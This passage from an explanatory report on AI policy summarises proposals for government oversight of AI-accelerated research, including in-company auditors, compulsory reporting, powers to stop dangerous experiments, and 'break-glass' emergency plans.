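Governments would also need data that companies now publish only when they choose. According to InfoCom, the September paper proposes auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. It also proposes that governments be able to stop dangerous experiments and have emergency plans ready before any acceleration begins. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a second RAND paper with similar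 advice, which recommends that the US spend money now to keep its options open, including on "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Such a plan can start from a reported measurement, even if forecasters disagree on the year.
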